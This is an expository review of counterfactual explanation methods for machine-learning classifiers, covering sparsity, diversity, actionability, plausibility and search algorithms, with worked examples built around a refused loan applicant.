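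Of the 29 algorithms in the table by Verma and colleagues, 18 deal with sparsity in some way. Nine use the L1 norm, only two impose a hard limit, and two restore features afterwards, one of which also uses the L1 norm.

Ustun and colleagues warn that a person may follow a short list exactly and still fail because she has changed another feature that the list didn't mention. They suggest telling her which other features must stay as they are, which would help but makes the explanation longer again.

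### How many changes people want

Researchers usually justify sparsity by saying that people understand short explanations more easily. Keane and colleagues complain that this argument rests on intuition, "sometimes with a hand-wave" to psychological research on memory. Few researchers commit to a number of changed features. Of those who do, some aim for one or two, while others accept between 8 and 30.

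Part of this gap comes from differences in the data. Martens and Provost, at the high end, delete words from web pages, where eight words out of several hundred is a small change. Eight changes to a loan application would alter most of the form. What counts as one feature is also debatable, since a person may see a group of pixels or a whole phrase as a single item.

The early user studies don't help to choose how many changes a counterfactual should contain. According to Keane and colleagues, the studies that found counterfactuals useful in general all showed people explanations with a single change. Keane and colleagues credit a group at the University of Ulm with the first direct tests of sparsity, in a series of studies from 2020. People in those studies rated explanations with two or three changes as much better than those with one.

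In one of these studies, *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (2020), Förster, Klier and colleagues had 164 participants evaluate explanations from several representative methods. In their summary, they name concreteness, coherence and relevance as the decisive qualities and don't mention length. That may explain the preference. "With 10 more income" may seem arbitrary, whereas "with 6 more income and 2 less debt" may sound more like a coherent description of someone who is better off.

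The result casts doubt on the idea that one change is always best, but it is weaker evidence for two or three as a general rule. According to Keane and colleagues, the studies varied the median number of changes while assessing different methods, so other differences between the methods may have affected the ratings. People may also like an explanation that they would find harder to act on. The question was still open in 2024, when *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) looked for a "sweet-spot" of complexity by measuring how much people valued several types of explanation, including counterfactuals.

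Keane and colleagues propose reporting how many of a method's counterfactuals have one, two, three, four or five changes, because an average can hide a few with very many changes. They would be suspicious of a method whose counterfactuals mostly had more than four. For tabular data this seems a sensible working rule, though it isn't a finding about human memory.

### More than one answer

The refused applicant may be unable to earn more, and then the nearest counterfactual is useless to her even if it is short. The bank usually doesn't know this. If it offers several options, one is more likely to suit her, provided that they differ. Guidotti describes a customer who is told she would have got a loan with an income of $14,800, $15,000 or $15,100. Three different options would help her more, such as earning more, owning a car or paying off her other debts.

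Most methods didn't try to offer a person several counterfactuals to choose from. The table by Verma and colleagues lists only eight of its 29 algorithms as doing so, although that count leaves out at least the method by Ustun and colleagues.

The easiest way to get several answers is to run the search more than once, as Wachter and colleagues did from random starting points. Russell, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later pointed out that this can't work for linear classifiers, because the 2017 objective has only one minimum for any given λ. Every run on the loan model would therefore end at the same applicant. With more complicated models, the runs may end in different places, but this isn't guaranteed. When Mothilal and colleagues used repeated runs to look for ten counterfactuals per person on records of criminal defendants, most of the results were duplicates or invalid.

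Russell instead forbids the changes that earlier answers used. With the MAD-weighted distance, the procedure would go like this for the refused applicant:

1. The first search returns 10 more income.
2. With income fixed, the second returns 5 less debt.
3. With debt fixed too, the third returns 20 more years of age.
4. Fixing age as well would leave no solution, so the program drops that last rule. The search returns the same answer as before, and the procedure stops.

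These rules are slightly looser for features that can hold either a number or a code. For example, a credit file may record either the months since the last missed payment or a code meaning that no payment was missed. If an earlier answer changed the number of months, a later one may still switch to the code.

Ustun and colleagues forbid only the exact combination of features that an earlier answer used. This allows more options, but they may be very similar. If the applicant can change income and debt in whole thousands, the second answer would be to raise income by 8 thousand and cut debt by 1 thousand, at a distance of 0.92. Cutting debt by 5 thousand would come third. Their own example for a credit-card client has five options, and four of them require a larger latest payment, of between $500 and $790. A client who can't afford that has only one option, a zero balance in more months.

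Karimi and colleagues rule out any new answer within a chosen distance of the earlier ones, so the result depends on that distance. If the second answer has to be at least 0.5 away from the first, the nearest one is still mostly a raise, with 7.6 more income and 1.2 less debt.

### The determinant in DiCE

All of these procedures find one answer at a time. DiCE searches for the whole set at once and includes a score for its variety in the objective. For each pair of counterfactuals cᵢ and cⱼ, it computes a similarity

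Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

which is 1 for identical counterfactuals and falls towards 0 as they move apart. These numbers form a square table, or matrix, and the diversity score is its determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², so it is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they are very different.

Take the applicant with 10 more income and the one with 5 less debt. Their MAD-weighted distance is 10/12 + 5/4 = 2.08. The similarity is 1/3.08 = 0.32, and the determinant is 1 − 0.32² = 0.89. If the second option is instead 10.1 more income, the distance is only 0.1/12 = 0.008 and the determinant is 0.02. (DiCE averages over the features instead of adding them up, which would give 0.65 and 0.006.)

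With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant has the advantage of penalising near-duplicates more heavily than the average distance between pairs does. For the set of higher income, lower debt and higher age, the determinant is 0.83. If the third option is instead a raise of 10.1, it drops to 0.01, because the near-duplicate makes two rows of the matrix almost identical. The average distance falls less sharply, from 3.1 to 1.4. DiCE optimises the determinant, but Mothilal and colleagues use the average distance to evaluate the finished sets.

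The full objective for k counterfactuals is

minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired decision. It falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the boundary, so moving it further doesn't reduce the penalty. The second term is the average distance from the applicant, and the third is the determinant. After trying various values, Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1.

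*Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a baseline, with the same determinant and MAD-scaled distance.

### What diversity costs

The second and third terms, for closeness and diversity, conflict. The closest possible set consists of many copies of the nearest counterfactual, so it has no diversity. Any different counterfactual has to be further away.

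If we ignore the first term, the pair of 10 more income and 5 less debt has an average distance of 1.04 and a total of 0.5 × 1.04 − 0.89 = −0.37. The pair of nearly identical raises is closer, with an average distance of 0.84, but its total is 0.40. Lower totals are better, so DiCE's usual weights clearly favour the varied pair. If λ₂ were 0.1, the totals would be 0.43 for the varied pair and 0.42 for the two raises, so the applicant would get two versions of the same advice.

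Mothilal and colleagues saw this trade-off between diversity and closeness in tests with 500 people from each of four datasets. Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, and on loan data their numerical features were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler methods. But they were also further from the original person. The step that undoes small changes brought them closer and made them sparser, but it lost some variety in which features changed.

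However, the method with more diverse sets isn't always the one with more distant counterfactuals. On linear models, DiCE's sets were more diverse than those from Russell's method, and on two of the datasets they were also closer and sparser. One reason may be that, as in the loan example, a rule against reusing features soon leaves only changes that are hard to make, such as waiting twenty years, whereas DiCE can reuse income in a different combination.

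Searching for diverse counterfactuals can produce alternatives very unlike the original person. In one example, a model predicted that a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job earned no more than $50,000. One of DiCE's four alternatives was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree, and another was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. It is hard to see how she could act on the first.

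Another reason to offer several counterfactuals is that they may help the applicant understand the model. In the loan example, she can learn from the three single changes, but not from any one of them, that 10 of income, 5 of debt and 20 years of age change the score by the same amount. If she knows that the score is linear, she can then work out every other combination, such as earning 4 more and owing 3 less.

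Mothilal and colleagues tried to measure this benefit without human subjects. They gave a very simple program the original person and up to ten counterfactuals, and it classified each new case by the nearest of these examples. For cases close to the original person, it matched the model's output about as well as LIME, which fitted a linear model to 5,000 samples. This is encouraging, but people may not generalise from examples the way the program does.

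How much diversity is useful depends on what the applicant wants to know. If she only wants the loan, an option she can't carry out adds nothing, however different it is from the others. DiCE lets her hold some features constant or limit their range and then search again, so that the options differ in changes she might actually make.

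## Actionability and plausibility

Researchers often call a change "feasible" if the person could make it, but the word has other meanings in this literature. Guidotti records it as another name for both actionability, which is about whether the person can carry out the changes, and plausibility, which is about whether the counterfactual looks like a realistic case. Verma and colleagues use it for a third property, consistency with the known causal relations between features.

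### Three meanings of "feasible"

The refused loan applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and an age of 30. Suppose again that each extra 1 of income lowers her debt by 0.25. Suppose also that the bank's records contain many people like the first two below, but nobody with an income of 40 and no debt. The model would approve all three:

| Altered applicant | Resembles known applicants | Changes only what she can act on | Respects causal relations |
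|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 12, age 28 | yes | no | no |
| Income 50, debt 15, age 30 | yes | yes | no |
| Income 40, debt 0, age 30 | no | yes | yes |

The first would require her to get younger, and in the second the raise should have brought her debt down to 12.5. A method that always returned counterfactuals like the first would score 100% in a table where feasibility means resemblance and 0% in a table where it means either of the other properties. Someone who compared the two tables would think one of them was wrong.

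Published feasibility scores can mislead in a similar way, because papers define "feasible" differently. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019), whose F stands for "feasible", calls a counterfactual feasible if a chain of similar real cases leads to it from the person's present position. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) instead scores feasibility as the share of counterfactuals that obey rules such as "nobody gets younger". On Folktables, a large collection of US census records, *FCx* found no outliers among FACE's counterfactuals but gave the method a feasibility score of only 4%.

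FACE has an option that excludes counterfactuals in which a person gets younger. Markou and colleagues presumably ran FACE without it, since no counterfactual could have broken the rule with the option on. Their own method was trained on the rules that the score measures, which gave it an advantage.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of their table. On the same data, DiCE changed 1.53 features on average, and 1.48 of these were categorical, so it can rarely have changed anyone's age. Leaving age unchanged satisfies the rule as printed, yet DiCE scored 8%. Perhaps the rule they applied was stricter than the printed one.

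### Which changes a person can make

The simplest way to handle actionability is to give the search a list of features it may change. Guidotti counts a counterfactual as actionable if it differs from the original only in those features. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* sorts features into three classes instead of two. A person can change some features directly, such as her bank balance. She can change others only indirectly, such as her credit score, which may rise if she pays her debts regularly. She can't change features such as her birthplace at all.

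A simple list of features that the search may change works poorly for the middle class of features, those that a person can change only indirectly. If the credit score is on the list, the search may tell someone to raise it by 50 points, which she has no direct way of doing. If it is off the list, the search assumes that her score will stay the same however much debt she pays off. According to Verma and colleagues, most methods that consider actionability nevertheless sort features into only two classes.

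Some actions are open to a person only under certain conditions. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* distinguishes four kinds:

| What the condition depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| The feature's own value before the action | A person's age can only rise |
| Another feature's value before the action | Someone on a temporary visa can't apply for credit |
| The feature's own value after the action | A patient may have heart surgery only if continued smoking won't undo the benefit |
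| Another feature's value after the action | A patient may have heart surgery only once medication has brought her blood pressure under control |

A program can treat such conditions as logical rules and search only among the changes that satisfy them. In the last example, the order also matters, because the medication has to come before the surgery. Most methods return only the final profile, and Verma and colleagues list giving advice in separate, ordered steps as an open problem.

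Guidotti adds that a combination of circumstances can be impossible even if each part is possible. Someone might be able to live in a certain town or hold a certain job, but not both. He knew of no method in his survey that deals with this. That seems to conflict with the table above, since two of its four conditions link one feature to another. The likely explanation is that a program can enforce such a rule once somebody has written it down, but can't identify impossible combinations on its own.

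Newer methods try to learn the combinations from data, with partial success. In *RealAC*, Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026) push their counterfactuals to preserve the mutual information between each pair of numerical features in the original data. Mutual information measures how much one feature reveals about another. In one of their artificial datasets, two features always add up to 100, and they concede that their method may break this rule unless someone supplies it. This is probably because mutual information captures the strength of a relation but not its form. It would be just as high if the two features always differed by 100.

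### From features to actions

Using a list of permitted changes also means assuming that each change corresponds to something a person can do. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this is often false. They accept that some advice is clear enough, since someone who needs fewer lines of credit can cancel a card. But "increase your income" might mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and these have different side effects.

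In their example, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job may reach the recommended income and still not get the loan, because his length of employment resets to zero. If he waits for a raise in his present job, both features improve, so he needs a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. Similarly, in the loan model, if the refused applicant waits two years for her raise, she will also be two years older, and a raise of 9 is enough: 49 − 30 + 16 = 35.

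The best advice also depends on timing. Suppose that an applicant could get credit with $5,000 more income or with six more months in his job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can change jobs at once, it is more useful to tell him about income. The distance between two profiles doesn't account for how long a change takes, how hard it is or how soon he needs the credit.

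Barocas and colleagues regard gaming as a special case of the same problem. A bank that recommends a change usually has one way of achieving it in mind, but the applicant may find another. They conclude that lenders could rule this out, and ensure that the advice is possible, only by building the model from features that cause the outcome. Few lenders could meet that standard.

Causal models address the part of this argument about side effects, though someone still has to specify which actions exist. Another reply is to ask the applicant. FACE lets her rule out steps she would refuse, such as getting divorced. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) builds questions about the user's preferences into the method. Verma and colleagues describe a method by Mahajan and co-authors that can learn preferences a person hasn't stated. Verma and colleagues also suggest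 an interactive service where the applicant could return from time to time to report changes and get new advice, which would help if her better job came with unexpected costs.

RealAC lets users freeze any feature they can't or don't want to change. It combines the original input x with the altered values x̂ that the search proposes:

x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂

The calculation is done for each feature separately, with m set to 1 if the feature is frozen and 0 if not. If the applicant freezes her income, the first term keeps it at 40 whatever value the search produces. Arefeen and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 13 features. The method performed well with up to about six frozen, but with more it changed fewer decisions and needed larger changes. They chose the frozen features at random and have not yet tested the method on real users. Real users' choices may be harder to satisfy,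 because an applicant may well freeze the features that matter most, while random choices will sometimes freeze features that hardly matter.

Barocas and colleagues see a dilemma in whether to ask applicants for their preferences. If the bank doesn't ask, it decides for the applicant what is best for her, which they call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". If it does ask, she has to give up some privacy. The bank could instead let her explore the effects of changes herself, but this would gradually reveal the model, and they doubt firms would accept that.

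Freezing features seems a reasonable compromise, because the applicant doesn't have to explain why she won't change them. It doesn't solve the original problem, though, because the bank learns that she won't change jobs, but neither of them learns how a raise in her present job would affect her other features.

### What a fixed feature can reveal

Verma and colleagues write that a recommended counterfactual should never change a fixed feature, but also that a model is biased if changing a legally sensitive feature changes its prediction. These statements are compatible because the first is about recommending changes to a person and the second is about testing the model for bias. If a bank changes only the sex recorded on an application and the decision changes, the model gives different decisions for two otherwise identical people, which is evidence about the model whether or not anyone can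 act on it.

Guidotti thinks that whether to allow such changes depends on who provides the explanation and whether they already know that the system is fair. But leaving these changes out is risky. Keane and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that avoided sensitive features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more. The study used ordinary explanations, not counterfactuals, but a list of actionable changes could easily mislead people in the same way.

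An auditor could run a separate search that changes only fixed features. Even if no such change reverses the decision, the model may still be biased, because it may rely on a substitute such as a postcode.

### Three versions of plausibility

A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable. In an example from *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, the United States refuses a visa to a Middle Eastern PhD student who wants to attend a conference. Students from other countries with a similar field and academic record probably got visas, so a counterfactual in which this student has a different birthplace is plausible, but the student can't change where they were born.

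Conversely, a person may take only actions that are open to her and end up with a profile so unusual that the model can't classify it with confidence. This might happen to the refused applicant if she paid off her whole debt on an income of 40.

The survey sorts the formal versions of plausibility into three groups. The weakest requires each feature to have an allowed value, which excludes an age of 400. But it checks features one at a time, so a 22-year-old with an income of 70 and no debt would pass as long as each value occurs somewhere in the data, even if no such person exists.

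Under the second version, the counterfactual must lie in a dense region of the data, where many similar cases exist, so combinations of values are taken into account. Guidotti's definition uses both versions, since he requires values within the observed range and a case that isn't an outlier.

The third version requires the counterfactual to be a real case from the data, or to be close to a typical one. A real case is certainly possible for somebody, but it may be very different from the case of the person who wants the explanation.

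Keane and colleagues compare two counterfactuals for an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One is a real recording from the dataset that the classifier puts in the other class, at a Manhattan distance of 38.29 from the original. The other is a synthetic recording produced by the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, at a distance of only 3.88. The synthetic recording changes less of the signal, but it contains an abrupt spike and falls outside the data distribution according to a statistical test for unusual cases.

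Keane and colleagues think that users would probably find neither explanation plausible, even though one is a real recording. They also complain that researchers define plausibility in whatever way suits their method and then measure that. For example, someone who builds a method to stay within the data distribution may cite its doing so as proof that its explanations are plausible. Measures of distance or density can't show whether people agree.

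### Outliers and density

A common measure of density is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a case is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score indicates an outlier. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a number of neighbours k. The reachability distance from a case to a neighbour is the actual distance between them, or the neighbour's distance to its own kth-nearest neighbour if that is larger.
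2. Average the reachability distances from the case to its k neighbours. The local density is 1 divided by this average.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of the case.

Suppose four approved applicants differ only in income, with incomes of 48, 50, 52 and 54, and k is 2. The average reachability distance is 3 for each of them, so their local density is 1/3. For a counterfactual with an income of 60, the nearest neighbours are 54 and 52. The reachability distances are 6 and 8, which average 7, so the outlier factor is (1/3) / (1/7) = 2.3.

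If the four incomes were 20, 30, 40 and 50, the same counterfactual would score only 1.3. It would be 10 away from its nearest neighbour instead of 6, but the applicants would also be much further from one another. The measure is called "local" because it compares the counterfactual's distance from its neighbours with their distances from one another.

The result depends on which cases serve as neighbours. Markou and colleagues define the factor over the set of counterfactuals, not over the original data, so a method could score close to 1 by giving everyone nearly the same unrealistic counterfactual. Their low scores therefore show that the counterfactuals lie near one another, which is weaker evidence of plausibility than it seems.

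DACE, a method by Kanamori and co-authors, builds the outlier factor into the search. It minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a weight times the outlier factor. The Mahalanobis distance is

d(x, x′) = √((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. A change that follows the usual pattern counts as small, and one that goes against it counts as large. Suppose that income and debt have a correlation of 0.8, because people who earn more also tend to borrow more. If both rise by one standard deviation, the distance is 1.05. If income rises and debt falls by the same amounts, it is 3.16. The ordinary Euclidean distance would be 1.41 in both cases.

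This makes the advice more typical, but not always more useful. The loan model favors people who earn more and owe less, but DACE would treat that combination as a large change, so an applicant who could manage both might never be advised to do so.

The outlier factor is also hard to optimise. *FOCUS* (2019), which introduced a rival method, reports that in every test DACE found counterfactuals for only some of the people, and that it couldn't handle large tree-based models. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses DACE's cost function for credit approval and tries to reduce the number of constraints the solver has to satisfy.

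### Scores from autoencoders

Distances are less informative for images and other data with many features, so some researchers use autoencoders instead. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs cases similar to its training data more accurately than others, so a larger error suggests a more unusual case.

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores based on this idea in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019). They train one autoencoder on the desired class, one on the original class and one on all the data. If these turn the counterfactual x′ into T(x′), O(x′) and A(x′), the scores are

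IM1 = ‖x′ − T(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − O(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖T(x′) − A(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means that the autoencoder for the desired class rebuilds the counterfactual better than the one for the original class. A low IM2 means that the autoencoder for the desired class and the one for all the data produce similar results.

IM1 has a weakness because it is a ratio of two errors. Errors of 2 and 8 give 0.25, and so do errors of 20 and 80, although both autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual far worse in the second case. A counterfactual that fits its new class poorly can therefore get a good score if it fits the original class even worse.

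This may explain why *DA-DGCEx* (2021) found that a lower IM1 often didn't mean a more realistic counterfactual. In its examples, the counterfactuals from Van Looveren and Klaise's own method looked less realistic and had a worse IM2 but a much better IM1. The comparison favours the paper's proposed method and relies partly on how the examples look, but the arithmetic supports its criticism of IM1.

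Researchers still use IM1. Arefeen and colleagues compared nine methods on diabetes data, and RealAC had the lowest (best) IM1 score. That score was 1.48, so even RealAC's counterfactuals resembled the original class more than the desired one.

Their tests also included counterfactuals from two language models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. On income data, 99.9% of o3-mini's counterfactuals fell within the valid region of the original data, the second-best result of the nine methods, but only 0.1% changed the decision. The model had no access to the classifier and barely altered the input, so its counterfactuals still resembled real people. Plausibility scores therefore mean little unless a large share of the counterfactuals also change the decision.

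### Connection to the training data

A counterfactual may also exist only because of a quirk in the classifier. For example, a complicated model may have a small pocket of "approve" inside a region where every past applicant was refused. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that doesn't cross the decision boundary connects it to a training case that the model correctly puts in the same class. In practice they use a chain of points, all in that class, with each less than a small distance ε from the next.

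They first measured how common such pockets are. For each person, they drew a sphere that reached to the nearest correctly classified case of the other class, filled it with random points and checked which of the counterfactuals among these were justified. If some were not, they counted the person as at risk. They then ran three existing methods on people for whom at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified:

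| Data and classifier | People or cases at risk | Justified counterfactuals in high-risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Artificial "half-moons", random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Criminal reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The ranges cover the three methods. The risk exists, but the worst results come from the flower data. The methods mostly avoided pockets on the reoffending data, where pockets were most common.

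Keane and colleagues cite this study as showing that up to 36% of the counterfactuals from some methods are outside the data distribution. This overstates the finding, because the figure comes from high-risk areas in one dataset. An unjustified counterfactual can also be within the distribution, since a pocket can lie among many real cases from the other class.

Guidotti presents justification as a way to check plausibility, but a justified counterfactual can still be implausible. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which has a straight decision boundary, never produces unjustified counterfactuals. The loan model doesn't either, because all approved applicants lie on one side of a flat surface and a path on that side connects any two of them. Even a counterfactual applicant aged 400 is therefore justified. The test detects quirks in the model, so it has to be used alongside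 a test for realistic values.

### How FACE finds a path

Poyiadzi and colleagues also look for a path, but theirs starts from the person who wants the explanation and runs through real cases. They object to advice such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary, which may be hard unless he first improves his skills. A realistic destination isn't enough if there is no realistic way to reach it. FACE works as follows:

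1. It treats each case in the training data as a point and links points that are close together.
2. It gives each link a length, which is the distance between the two points multiplied by a penalty for low density halfway between them.
3. It removes links that break the user's rules, such as a fall in age or a change of sex.
4. It picks out the cases that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
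5. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, to reach the nearest of these cases.

In the experiments, the penalty is −log(density). Suppose the bank has approved someone with an income of 42, a debt of 11 and an age of 31. This person is 4.6 away from the refused applicant in a straight line, but the density between them is only 0.01, so the penalty is 4.6 and the link is 21.1 long.

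A second approved person has an income of 48, a debt of 12 and an age of 32. The route to this person goes through someone with an income of 44, a debt of 14 and an age of 31. The two steps cover a distance of 8.8. The density along them is 0.3, which gives a penalty of 1.2, and multiplying the distance by the penalty gives a total length of 10.6. FACE chooses the second person, although the first is closer. According to Chou and colleagues, many researchers would still prefer the nearest counterfactual.

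Poyiadzi and colleagues add that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data is sparse. A borrower who follows advice into such a region may get the loan and then fail to repay it. They tested their method only on an artificial dataset and on two images of a handwritten zero. The method turned each zero into an eight through a smooth series of other digits. None of the tests involved people who had to follow a path.

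The rules in the third step matter because, without them, a path through dense data can easily require a person to become younger. The table by Verma and colleagues has "No" for whether FACE takes into account which features a person can change, but Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this knowledge as essential and provide a function for it. The entry may be "No" because the user has to supply the rules.

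FACE also needs a lot of memory on large datasets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so its tests used only a sample of the data. A full table of links between the roughly 900,000 Folktables records that Markou and colleagues used would have about 810 billion entries.

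*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the idea further by using a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on one another, to estimate how likely each point is. The method then searches for a path with low total negative log-likelihood, weighted by length. The path can pass between the recorded cases instead of jumping from one to the next.

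Both methods assume that a person can move through a region if other people are already there. But most datasets record each person only once. The applicant with an income of 44 and the one with an income of 48 may have had those incomes all their working lives, so the data doesn't show that anyone has moved from one income to the other. Records of the same people over several years would be better evidence of which steps are possible.

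## How the reviews classify the search algorithms

Reviewers have classified counterfactual search algorithms in three ways, and a method's category depends on which part of it they looked at. FACE searches for a path through real cases, while the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues adjusts the input values until the model gives the desired output. Both return an altered version of the applicant, but their search procedures have almost nothing in common.

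### Strategy, access and solver

Guidotti sorts methods by how they find a counterfactual. Of the 60 rows in his table, 30 are optimisation methods, which define a loss and pass it to an existing optimiser. Another 20 use heuristic search, which improves a candidate step by step with a rule of thumb and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Five use decision trees, and four choose or adapt cases from the data. The remaining row is the brute-force baseline, which tries every combination of values on a grid. With 20 values per feature, the loan model has 8,000 combinations, but a model with ten features has more than ten trillion.

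The two largest groups, optimisation and heuristic search, are hard to separate. Guidotti classifies CADEX as heuristic search, although he describes it as minimising a loss with a standard gradient optimiser. He also counts genetic algorithms as heuristics, while Verma and colleagues describe them as a way to solve an optimisation problem without gradients. The split of 30 to 20 therefore depends a good deal on Guidotti's judgement.

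Verma and colleagues first classify the algorithms by model access, meaning what a method needs from the model. Ten of their 29 algorithms need only the model's outputs. Nine need its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each feature, and eight need all its internals. Two can use either outputs or gradients. They write that a majority use gradients, but their table doesn't support this. The table's other columns record properties such as whether a method limits the number of changes or respects causal relations.

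*A survey of algorithmic recourse* compares methods in a table with two halves. One half describes the problem, listing the types of model, constraints and data that each method supports. The other describes the solution, listing the solver, the access to the model it needs, and whether the paper analyses optimality, running time and coverage. Coverage is the number of people for whom a method finds a plausible counterfactual if one exists. The survey also distinguishes models that return only a decision from models that return probabilities, which show whether a change has brought the applicant closer to approval.

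LORE and MACE show how much the choice of classification scheme matters. LORE, by Guidotti and co-authors, trains a small decision tree on cases similar to the applicant's. MACE, which Karimi, Barthe and colleagues published in 2019, translates the model into logical formulas.

| Scheme | LORE | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti | Decision tree; any model | Optimisation; any model |
| Verma and colleagues | Outputs only; any model | All internals; linear models |
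| *A survey of algorithmic recourse* | Genetic algorithm and heuristic; outputs only | Logical satisfiability; all internals |

Guidotti's label for LORE leaves out the genetic algorithm that supplies the tree's training cases, and the survey's label leaves out the tree. For MACE, the difference matters in practice. The "MA" in its name stands for "model-agnostic", and Guidotti's table also lists it as model-agnostic, because the translation works for many kinds of model. But an outside auditor who can only send applications to the bank and read the replies can't use it. The label "linear models" is too narrow, since Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, ran MACE on ensembles of decision trees.

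Access to the model and its training data seems the best place to start when choosing a method, because limited access rules some methods out completely. According to the survey, a company is unlikely to give a third party its training data, its model's parameters or even unlimited queries.

### Gradient descent on a loss

The 2017 method starts from an altered applicant and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the refused applicant, suppose λ is 1, distance is the sum of the squared changes, and each step is 0.05 times the gradient.

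| Step | Income | Debt | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 41 | 13 | 30.5 | 30.25 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 12.3 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 33.0 |

The steps shrink because the score gets closer to its target while the distance term pulls harder towards the original applicant. The score settles at 33.4, so the program has to raise λ and continue.

In the loan model the gradient of the score is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it varies, so the program has to recompute it at each step. If the program has access only to the score, it can estimate the gradient. According to Guidotti, the MACEM method does this by nudging the input in random directions and averaging the effects. The estimate is useless if the bank returns only "approve" or "refuse", since almost every small nudge leaves a refusal unchanged.

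Gradient-based search also fails on decision trees, even with full access to their internals. A tree's output stays constant between thresholds and then jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. FOCUS avoids this by replacing the trees with a smooth approximation, but a counterfactual that works for the approximation may fail on the real trees.

Gradient descent handles categorical features badly. Most programs use one-hot encoding, which turns a feature such as housing into several numbers, one each for "rents", "owns" and "lives with parents". Exactly one of these should be 1 and the rest 0, but gradient descent readily produces values in between. DiCE adds a penalty that pushes the numbers to sum to 1, but two values of 0.5 also sum to 1, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee a real category. Wachter and colleagues instead ran a separate search for each value of race. Verma and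 colleagues point out that this scales badly. Three categorical features with 4, 5 and 10 values require 200 searches to cover every combination.

Gradient descent can also stop at a poor local minimum or find nothing. Finding nothing doesn't show that the applicant has no counterfactual.

### Exact solvers

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with three decision trees and approves anyone who gets at least two votes:

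| Tree | Votes to approve if |
|---|---|
| 1 | Income is above 48 |
| 2 | Debt is at most 11 |
| 3 | Income is above 43 and debt is at most 13 |

The applicant gets no votes. Thresholds divide income into three intervals and debt into three, which makes nine boxes. Everyone in the same box gets the same decision, so a small change in her income or debt makes no difference unless it crosses a threshold. The bank approves three of the boxes, and their nearest corners are 7, 10 and 12 away from her by Manhattan distance. The best counterfactual is therefore an income just above 43 and a debt of 11.

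Nobody needs special software to check nine boxes. But a forest with ten features and 100 thresholds for each has more than 10²⁰ boxes, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. MACE does this with a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. It writes the model, the distance and the rules about permitted changes as logical formulas.
2. It asks a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, whether any approved applicant lies within a given distance.
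3. After a "yes" it tries a shorter distance, and after a "no" a longer one.
4. It stops when the gap between the longest "no" and the shortest "yes" is small enough.

For this applicant, the solver would find an approved applicant within a distance of 20 and within 10, none within 5, and one within 7.5. Fifteen halvings shrink the gap from 20 to less than 0.001. Whenever the solver finds none, it has proved that no approved applicant exists within that distance, so the last one it finds is almost exactly the nearest. If no permitted change would get her the loan, the solver can prove that too.

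Mixed-integer linear programming offers similar guarantees. It describes the problem with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Khouna and colleagues introduced a third approach, constraint programming, which works directly with the boxes and represents each feature by the number of the interval its value falls in. They compared exact methods on ten datasets and three types of tree ensemble, and constraint programming did best overall. A variant of satisfiability solving did particularly well when every tree cast one full vote, as in the example. Mixed-integer linear programming was competitive for some ensembles with weighted votes, especially if the bank could set up the problem once and reuse it for many applicants.

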